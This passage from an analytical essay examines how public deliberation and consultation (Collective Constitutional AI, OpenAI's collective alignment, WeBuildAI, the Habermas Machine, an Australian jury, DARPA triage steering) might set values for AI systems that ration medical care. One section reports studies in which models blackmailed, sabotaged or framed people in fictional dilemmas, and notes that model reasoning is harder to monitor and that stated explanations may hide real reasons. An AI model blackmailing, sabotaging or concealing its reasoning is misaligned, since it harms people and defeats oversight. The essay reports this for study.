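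*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the selection a kind of majority rule, which is only partly accurate. The smaller group can block a statement. A statement with 98% support in one group and 70% in the other scores 0.69 and fails, while one with 86% support in both scores 0.74 and passes. But a minority spread evenly across both groups can't block a statement, because if 10% of each group object, it still scores 0.81 and passes.

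The two lists shared about half of their ideas. The public's list put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested.

Its answers were also slightly less like Americans' political opinions, across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. People may well want a chatbot to avoid giving political opinions even though they have their own.

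The researchers had no direct measure of how well the model followed its principles. They also included each principle independently and left the model to resolve conflicts between them. This is a serious gap for rationing, because "Save as many years of life as possible" and "help the sickest patients" might each win 90% support, and a model trained on both would still have to choose between Nora and Walter by itself.

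### OpenAI's collective alignment

OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company compared the document with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each person reviewed five to 20 prompts on subjects where people disagree, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking.

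OpenAI then had one of its models, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers by applying the Model Spec. The model agreed with people about 80% of the time. If agreement means putting two answers in the same order, a random ranking would agree 50% of the time. The 80% figure may overstate how well the Model Spec matches people's preferences, because the model's earlier training had included data on human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the rules. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

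To look for improvements, the company had a model search the disagreements for patterns, propose new wording, and test whether that wording brought the rankings closer to people's. Separately, a researcher read people's answers and wrote proposals. The researcher inferred from one conversation that people would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, a point the automated method had missed.

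Staff then adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. They considered risks that participants had not been asked about, such as large-scale political manipulation. OpenAI acknowledges that it never checked the final proposals with participants, and that participants judged each answer without weighing one principle against another. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it is still investing in this kind of public feedback.

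### Voting on food deliveries

Volunteers for 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh, drive surplus food from shops and other donors to places such as food pantries and shelters. Its staff chose where each donation went, often based on convenience, and 20% of the recipient organisations got 70% of the donations. Sharing the food more fairly could mean longer drives. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) spent a year helping the people involved decide how to handle this tradeoff.

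Researchers built 23 models, each representing the priorities of one participant (or, in one case, a couple). The participants were staff, donors, volunteers and employees of recipient organisations. Each answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two organisations should get a donation, given facts such as travel time, local poverty and the date of the last delivery. Software learned from the answers how much weight to give each fact, a method also used with choices between kidney patients. Fifteen participants also wrote their own points systems and then chose whichever version represented them better. Ten chose the learned weights and five chose their own points.

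The two methods sometimes brought out different values in the same person. One staff member gave priority to poverty and income when she wrote rules, but to travel time when she compared cases, because the cases reminded her of her daily work. She kept the version based on comparisons because she found it more realistic. A shelter director instead chose his own points over the learned weights because he thought policy should come from principles, even though his points predicted only 76% of his answers and the learned weights predicted 90%.

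For each donation, every model ranks all the suitable organisations. The software gives an organisation more points the higher a model ranks it, then adds up the points, a method called the Borda count. Participants thought some groups should have more votes than others. On average, they gave staff 46 votes out of 100, recipient organisations 24, volunteers 19 and donors 11. In this invented example, everyone within a group agrees, and first place earns two points per vote and second place earns one.

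| Group | Votes | Nearby pantry | Shelter in a poor area | After-school club |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Recipient organisations | 24 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Volunteers | 19 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Donors | 11 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Total points | | 141 | 135 | 24 |

The pantry gets the food, but if each group had 25 votes, the shelter would win by 150 points to 125. Deciding how many votes each group gets is therefore also a value tradeoff. Only three staff members shared the largest block of votes.

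Lee and colleagues tested the system on 1,760 past donations. The half of the organisations that received least got about 20% of the donations, up from about 5% under the dispatchers. Random allocation spread the food even more evenly, so this result mostly reflects how unevenly the dispatchers had distributed donations. The median poverty rate in the areas served rose from 18.3% to 21.6%, which is better evidence that the participants' priorities mattered, because neither the dispatchers nor random allocation had favoured poor areas. The median distance fell from 6.15 miles to 5.5.

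Of these projects, this one came closest to an automated allocator, but participants never agreed on how many extra miles food should travel to reach a poorer neighbourhood. The software settled that tradeoff anew with each vote. It recommended 12 organisations, and a dispatcher made the final choice. The researchers had not tried the system on live deliveries when the paper appeared. They also built no models for the people who eat the food. They relied on staff at pantries and shelters to represent those people, partly because 412 Food Rescue had no contact details for the people themselves.

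Participants could see how the groups' priorities differed. One volunteer trusted the organisation less after she saw how little weight its staff gave to poverty, though she still thought the algorithm was fair. Staff learned that they disagreed with one another about what size of organisation to favour, and that they had overestimated how much volunteers cared about short drives.

*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster et al., 2022) describes an experiment in which an AI system invented a rule for sharing money and people only voted on it. Players in an online game started with unequal sums and chose how much to put into a shared fund. The system learned a rule for dividing the proceeds that reduced the initial inequality and penalised players who held back, and it won a majority of the votes. The players voted after experiencing the rule. A transplant network could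 not easily copy this, because patients who died on the waiting list could not vote.

### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine doesn't set a model's values. It helps people to write a joint statement, which could make panels quicker and cheaper to run. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, named it after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who wrote about how people reach agreement through free discussion. It works as follows:

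1. About five people each write a private paragraph on a question, such as whether to privatise the NHS.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements. A second predicts how each person would rank them, and the system uses these predictions to hold a simulated election.
3. People rank the best drafts themselves and write private criticisms of the winner.
4. The system revises the statement in light of the criticisms, and people rank the new versions.

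The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. In 75 groups, participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators were other participants who had some training and were promised a bonus, so the result doesn't show that the machine would do better than a professional mediator.

Group members also moved closer together. The gap between the shares of a group who agreed and disagreed with a proposal (20 percentage points if 60% agree and 40% disagree) grew by about eight points on average after people used the machine. It did not change in groups whose members only read one another's opinions. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and their views had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. Tessler and colleagues found similar effects in an online assembly of 200 people representative of the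 UK population, though it met for only three hours and heard no experts.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises several criticisms. Volpe argues that Habermas never meant consensus to be the goal of discussion. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, examines how the machine's objective, training data and voting method each build in a view of what deliberation is for. According to MINT's *Letter in Science (2025)*, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg suggest that participants may have trusted the machine because they misunderstood such design choices.

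Tessler and colleagues answer the point about consensus by saying that a statement can describe a disagreement, and that people may endorse it because they think the process was fair. This is a good answer for a debate about national pride, but a hospital needs a more specific statement, and the easiest way to get everyone's approval is to be vague. A whole group might approve "Severity should matter, but so should the chance of survival" without settling how much weight severity should get. A better test would be to have the machine draft statements that include a number, alongside examples of who would gain and lose, and see whether people still approved.

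*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) warns that a model may predict votes less accurately for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to express their views. Their simulated votes would then represent them badly while counting as much as anyone else's. People rank the final drafts themselves, but only after the machine has chosen which drafts they see.

Some people may not want to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports a survey of 1,850 people in Germany, who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI helped to run it, particularly if they were already sceptical of AI. *Habermolt* (2026) has AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because reading, writing and coming back to a discussion take so much time. But participants in NICE's panels changed their minds partly by spending hours on the evidence, and someone who sends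 a representative may miss that chance to reconsider.

### An Australian jury on AI in health care

In March and April 2023, 28 Australians met as a citizens' jury to decide when, if ever, their health system should use AI to detect or diagnose disease. The organisers wrote to 6,000 randomly selected households and picked volunteers who together resembled the population. The jurors spent 15 days learning and talking online and three days together in Sydney, where they wrote their recommendations. The share of jurors who felt knowledgeable about AI rose from 11% to 86%.

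Frost, Aquino and colleagues later used the jury to pilot a framework for judging how well such events are run (*Towards Evidence of Rigour in Empirical Deliberative Democratic Methods*, 2026). They checked 77 items against questionnaires, documents and transcripts. Seven items were untested or didn't apply, and the jury met 67 of the other 70. Three of the four people who assessed it had helped to run it, so an outside team might have been stricter.

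All three failures were about openness over who had shaped the event. The organisers did not publish the names of everyone who influenced the design, did not tell jurors who had chosen the evidence, and did not make those people declare conflicts of interest publicly. Nearly a third of the jurors also wanted more time, although each had spent at least 24 hours on it.

A high score is weak evidence that a jury will affect policy, because an institution could run a jury that scores almost perfectly and then ignore it. Frost and colleagues counted the item on involving decision-makers as met, with room for improvement, but they acknowledge that few relevant policymakers took part.

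### A sound start, or consultation under another name?

| Project | What people produced | How it affected a system | Who had the final say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | Principles for a chatbot | Researchers trained an experimental model on them | The researchers |
| OpenAI's collective alignment | Rankings of answers, with reasons | OpenAI changed parts of its Model Spec | OpenAI's staff |
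| WeBuildAI | A model of each participant's priorities | The models voted on each donation | A dispatcher |
| Habermas Machine | Group statements | It didn't | Nobody had to act on them |
| Australian jury | Recommendations | It didn't directly | Policymakers |

A defender of these projects could say that a chatbot needs general principles because it answers questions on every subject and nobody could agree on a number for each. Huang and colleagues showed that the public's principles can change a model's behaviour without making it less capable. They and OpenAI also published their data, so a critic can try a different cut-off or look for a minority that lost out. OpenAI also had a fair reason to keep the final say, because participants saw one conversation at a time and could not judge what would happen if millions of people used the same rule.

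Critics can point to how much the developers controlled. Anthropic's team wrote the first 21 statements, based seven of them on the company's own principles, and decided how many ideas to keep. OpenAI chose the prompts and says it was less likely to adopt changes to the highest-ranking rules in its Model Spec, so the public had the least influence over those rules. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) also found that projects that call themselves participatory have no shared set of principles, so there is no common standard to hold developers to.

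OpenAI's project is a consultation, which is fine if the organiser calls it one and explains what it did with the answers. NICE's panels also only advise, but NICE is accountable to voters through ministers, while a company is not accountable in this way to the people it surveys.

The stakes also differ, because someone who dislikes a chatbot's manner can adjust its settings or use another, but a patient can't choose a different national waiting list. A public body that wants more than a consultation should therefore say in advance which results it will adopt and what could justify an exception. It should also show participants the final rule, with examples of patients it would move up and down the list, and publish how many participants still support it.

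## Can agreed values govern an AI system in cases nobody discussed?

A public body can only ask people about cases that someone has thought of. An automated allocator will eventually encounter a case that nobody anticipated, such as a new kind of drug or a patient whose two rare diseases fall under different rules. It will handle that case as people would want only if the values they agreed on for other cases also apply to this one.

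### What a formula can't decide

In May 2026 Küçükuncular and the health economist Tony Culyer argued that a formula can aid judgement but can't determine whether its inputs and threshold are right, or whether a case deserves an exception. In the lecanemab appeal, for example, no formula could settle the dispute over one input, how much the disease affects carers.

Küçükuncular and Culyer distinguish algorithms from consultation and deliberation. An algorithm combines inputs by fixed steps. In a consultation, an institution collects views and then decides on its own, as ministers did before they took control of NICE's threshold. Deliberation requires people to answer one another's reasons, and some of them change their minds, as members of NICE's Citizens Council did about severity. Real institutions often mix these methods. OHE (2009), a briefing on a seminar Culyer gave in 2008, describes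 a continuum from formulas to "pure" deliberation. Structured discussions fall in between and use weights from the participants or from outside. The US lung committee worked somewhere in the middle.

Holmes, whose software roughly reproduced NICE's recommendations, worries more about decisions relying too little on a formula than too much, and would like the public to help choose weights for considerations such as inequality. The two positions are partly compatible, because a committee could use the public's weights in ordinary cases and keep the power to declare a case unusual. They conflict over how often the committee should use that power.

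The answer depends on whether the committee's exceptions improve on the formula, which is hard to measure. A good test is whether the committee has a general reason for an exception that also holds in similar cases. Most of the changes the Oregon commissioners made by hand failed this test. Agreement with earlier verdicts can't be the test, because the earlier committees may have been wrong.

### Does the objection hold against language models?

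The objection applies more to a weighted sum than to a language model. A model can read a panel's reasons as well as its votes, find the closest earlier decisions, point out that a company's estimate leaves out carers, and argue for an exception. Committees do much the same work when they read documents and compare cases, so anyone who thinks software could never do it well needs a further argument.

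Even if a model predicted every verdict of a NICE committee for five years, it would have no authority to reject a drug, just as a lawyer who could predict every ruling of a court would have no authority to sentence anyone. And if the committee changed its mind about what matters, a model trained to match its old verdicts would continue to decide as the committee used to.

An institution can delegate authority to a computer. The US transplant network already does this when software ranks candidates for a donor lung, and the critics of the 2025 reweighting objected to the weights and the process, not to the software. But the network's weighted sum lists everything that can affect a patient's rank. A language model given instructions in English has to fill gaps that the writers didn't notice, so they can't have approved how it fills them.

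The model's explanations may not reveal it either. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Committee members can also give a respectable reason for a vote cast on a hunch, but they can question one another before they vote, and one member's hunch doesn't decide thousands of cases.

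A published explanation of an AI system's rationing decision is weaker evidence than it looks, because it may not give the real reason. A hospital could test the explanation by changing the fact it cites. If kidney failure is the stated reason for a patient's lower rank, but the rank stays the same when the hospital removes kidney failure from the record, something else determined the rank.

### Do trained values carry over?

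The best evidence comes from AI companies' attempts to make their models behave well in general. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used fictional dilemmas in which a model could blackmail an engineer, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did such things in 22% of tests.

The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations, but the rate fell only to 15%. When the examples also showed the assistant reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples brought it to about 1%. Conversations in which the model advises a user facing a dilemma did just as well with one twenty-eighth as much text, although they looked much less like the test. This result depended on the quality of the advice. In the last step of preparation, Claude rewrote each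 answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, and without that step the rate was 19%.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems behaving admirably. Together these cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In related experiments, the benefit of the documents lasted through further training. Training on examples that closely resembled the test improved the test score but not the results of a broader audit. A transplant authority should therefore withhold some of its test cases from developers, because a system trained on all of them could score well and still handle other patients badly.

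These findings support teaching a model why a rationing rule exists. But almost everyone agrees that an assistant shouldn't blackmail people, so the model only had to recognise a known wrong in a new setting. In hard rationing cases, two accepted aims conflict, and a model could understand both perfectly and still not know how much of one to give up for the other.

A general moral outlook would not settle these value tradeoffs. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) describes an attempt to train a small open model on constitutions based on different ethical theories. Under the consequentialist constitution, the right action is the one that brings about the best outcomes, relative to a theory of value. A model could learn this completely and still need someone to specify whether three lives of ten years are better than one of 60.

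Examples alone can also teach the wrong rule. Anthropic has published a proposal to train models on documents explaining a specification before showing them examples of good behaviour, because the examples may not show which lesson is intended. Suppose a model learns from 500 decisions in which a panel put children first. The panel may have favoured people who had lived the fewest years, or people with the most years left. Both reasons could fit all 500 decisions, but they would lead to different choices between a child who will live five more years and a 30-year-old who will live 50. If the panel wrote down its reason, the model at least has a chance of choosing as the panel would.

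Lindsey, writing seven months after Kutasov and colleagues, was more pessimistic, saying that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both accounts can be true, since some methods generalised in Kutasov's tests and others didn't. An institution can't tell in advance whether its system's training will generalise, so it has to test the system on unfamiliar cases.

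### Giving a model its priorities in writing

Instead of training a model, a hospital can state its priorities in the instructions that it gives the model with each case. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) tests this for emergency triage, using 1,248 variants of its cases. The instructions told each model how much worse it is to miss an emergency than to refer someone unnecessarily. If a missed emergency is *R* times as bad, the model should refer any patient whose chance of having an emergency is above this threshold:

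Threshold = 1 ÷ (1 + *R*)

When *R* is 4, the threshold is 20%, and when *R* is 19, it is 5%. *R* can also be calculated from the threshold. If a model told to use an *R* of 19 refers patients only at 20% or above, it is acting as if *R* were 4. The researchers calculated the ratio implied by each model's decisions and compared it with the one in the instructions.

GPT-5.4 followed the instructions well even with very little reasoning. GPT-5-mini, and DeepSeek's models with reasoning switched off, barely changed their thresholds when the instructions changed a lot. The Claude models moved in the right direction but generally not far enough. When given no priority, each model applied its own, which clinicians could not easily predict. Newer models have since replaced some of these, so the ranking matters less than the method, which lets an institution check whether a model is using the tradeoff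 it was told to use, at least when the tradeoff is a single number.

Other researchers have tried to steer models with descriptions of a decision-maker's character. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) introduced medical triage scenarios for this purpose. Each answer represents a high or low level of an attribute such as fairness, risk aversion or "moral desert" (how much a patient deserves help). In a demonstration in *ALIGN* (2025), a thief has worse injuries than the person who tried to stop the theft. The model normally treats the thief first, but when its instructions call for high moral desert, it treats the other patient first and cites that person's "moral merit".

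The steering worked, but many hospitals would forbid the result. The scenarios also mostly test one attribute at a time, so they can show that a model responds to "fairness", but not how many lives it would give up for fairness.

The largest effort of this kind is In the Moment, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) says the programme aims to build algorithms for battlefield triage that share key attributes of trusted humans, and to score how closely they match. *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making* (McVay, de Visser and colleagues) reports results for four attributes: whether someone gives priority to blameless patients, to members of their own unit, to their own safety, and to searching for more casualties over treating those already found. Steered models matched their targets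 better than unsteered ones on all four attributes and on combinations of attributes taken from real people.

The evaluation team then showed AI decisions to 64 military medical staff. The staff trusted a decision-maker more when its choices were closer to their own, but the correlation was only about 0.22, which accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in trust. When they had to delegate to either a steered or an unsteered system, they chose the steered one 85% of the time.

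Trust of this kind is a poor guide for a public allocator. A medic who favours their own unit would tend to trust a system that does the same, but patients from other units would have good reason not to. A public institution also needs staff to apply its rule when they disagree with it. McVay and colleagues took their targets from individuals, so their results don't show whether medics would accept a profile that a public body had chosen.

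One part of the programme's design would still be useful to such a body. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026), an account by one of the contractors, explains that a language model scores each option on the relevant attributes, and a separate statistical step makes the recommendation. A transplant authority could publish the weights used in the second step and change them without retraining the model. It would still have to check the first step, because a model that scores "severity" may count pain or the family's distress even if nobody decided that it should.

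### A ventilator rule meets a drug

Suppose a region has agreed on a rule for ventilators after consulting a citizen panel. The rule aims to save as many lives as possible and never counts disability against a patient. An available ventilator goes to the patient whose chance of survival it would raise the most, with a lottery for ties. After five days, doctors may move it from a patient who isn't improving to someone else.

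The hospital now runs short of a drug. It has four vials, enough to give either Elena or Sam a full course or both of them half a course each. A full course would raise Elena's chance of survival by 30 percentage points and Sam's by 24. The table shows how many more patients would survive if the hospital faced the same choice 100 times.

| Policy | Extra survivors like Elena | Extra survivors like Sam | Total |
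|---|---|---|---|
| Full course to Elena | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Half a course each, if half courses work well | 22 | 15 | 37 |
| Half a course each, if half courses work badly | 16 | 10 | 26 |
| Equal lottery for the full course | 15 | 12 | 27 |

If the allocator applied the ventilator rule literally, it would rank the patients and give Elena everything. When half courses work well, that loses seven lives, even though the region aimed to save as many as possible. That aim still applies, but the allocator has to compare vials instead of patients. A capable language model that had read the panel's reasons could probably work this out, and few people would object.

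When half courses work badly, saving the most lives again means giving Elena the full course, which saves 30 lives in 100 cases. Splitting the course saves 26 but gives both patients some help. The panel had no reason to discuss splitting when it considered ventilators, since half a ventilator is usually no use to anyone. Some members may have accepted that one patient gets nothing only because they saw no alternative. A model could quote the panel's report in favour of either policy. Someone with authority has to decide whether treating both patients is worth losing four more lives in 100 cases, and whether a lottery, which would lose three more, would be fairer.

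Other parts of the rule need different amounts of work:

| Part of the ventilator rule | What happens with the drug |
|---|---|
| Never count disability against a patient | Carries over unchanged |
| Estimates of survival | Need new medical data but no new value judgement |
| Lottery for ties | Needs a decision, because tied patients could share the drug |
| Move the ventilator after five days | Doctors can withhold the remaining vials but can't take back what they have given |
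| Use any free ventilator at once | Needs a decision, because the hospital can keep vials for sicker patients who may arrive tomorrow |

If Sam were much heavier, he might need twice as many vials for the same benefit, and a rule that compared vials would put him last. Tennessee had agreed that hospitals could not lower a patient's priority because age or disability meant they would need a ventilator longer. That agreement doesn't settle whether the same reasoning protects someone who needs more of a drug because of their size, which is a question about values.

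### Who should do what?

The example suggests a way to divide the work between the institution, the developers and the people who handle difficult cases.

1. The institution sets the aims, the limits and any weights that people have accepted. It also writes test cases with the answers it expects, and keeps some of them from the developers.
2. The developers build the system, run the tests and publish the results, including the failures.
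3. The system sends unclear cases to people whom the institution has authorised to decide them, and they record their reasons.
4. On fixed dates, the institution reviews those decisions, revises the rule and adds new test cases.

The third step depends on recognising an unclear case. Language models can't yet do this reliably by themselves, since those that Dickerson and colleagues trained on people's choices often failed to flip a coin where people did. If people have agreed only that a severity point is worth between half a point and one point, a simple check is to rank Nora and Walter at both ends of that range. Nora gets the bed at one end and Walter at the other, so the agreement doesn't settle the case. The system should also refer any case with a feature that none of the test cases had, such as a treatment that patients can share.

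This arrangement works worst when time is short. A committee can't meet while a donor lung is waiting, and even a doctor on call may have only minutes. The institution could choose a temporary rule for such cases in advance and review the results afterwards. An equal lottery between Nora and Walter would be defensible, because the people consulted had not agreed on anything that would put either first.

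Referrals also cost money. If a system handles 1,000 cases a day, refers 5% to human reviewers and each review takes 20 minutes, the reviews require almost 17 hours of staff time a day. A wider range of acceptable weights produces more referrals, so an institution short of staff would be tempted to narrow the range and claim more agreement than it has. Publishing the range and the evidence for it would make such a claim easier to spot. The cost should fall considerably over time, because one decision about sharing the drug can settle every later case of the same kind.

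Doctors will learn how to get their patients a higher rank. Some in Oregon recorded a diagnosis that Medicaid would pay for. If a language model reads referral letters, a well-written letter might also raise a patient's score without any medical difference. Developers can test for this by submitting the same patient with several differently worded letters, and auditors can compare a random sample of letters with test results and hospital records. Hiding the weights would make cheating harder, but then patients could not challenge them. It is better to publish the weights and hide only some of the test cases, then publish those cases after each review and write new ones.

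Patients and companies also need a way to challenge the system's output before anyone relies on it. *Pre-Deliberative Contestability for AI in Health Technology Assessment* points out that there is no AI-specific process for challenging AI-derived evidence before it reaches a committee. Once a committee has based its discussion on an estimate, a challenger has to overturn the committee's conclusion as well as the estimate.

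Regions that disagree could use the same software with different instructions. Ontario could tell it to break ties by lottery, and Quebec could tell it to put stage of life first. This would be much cheaper than building a separate system for each, but it works only if the model follows each set of instructions fully. Suppose one region says that a missed emergency is four times as bad as a needless referral, and another says 19 times. A model that only partly adjusts to each region's instructions might act on ratios of 6 and 12. The probability of an emergency at which it refers a patient would then fall from 20% to about 14% in the first region and rise from 5% to about 8% in the second. Both regions would get a compromise that neither had chosen, so each has to test the system against its own rule.
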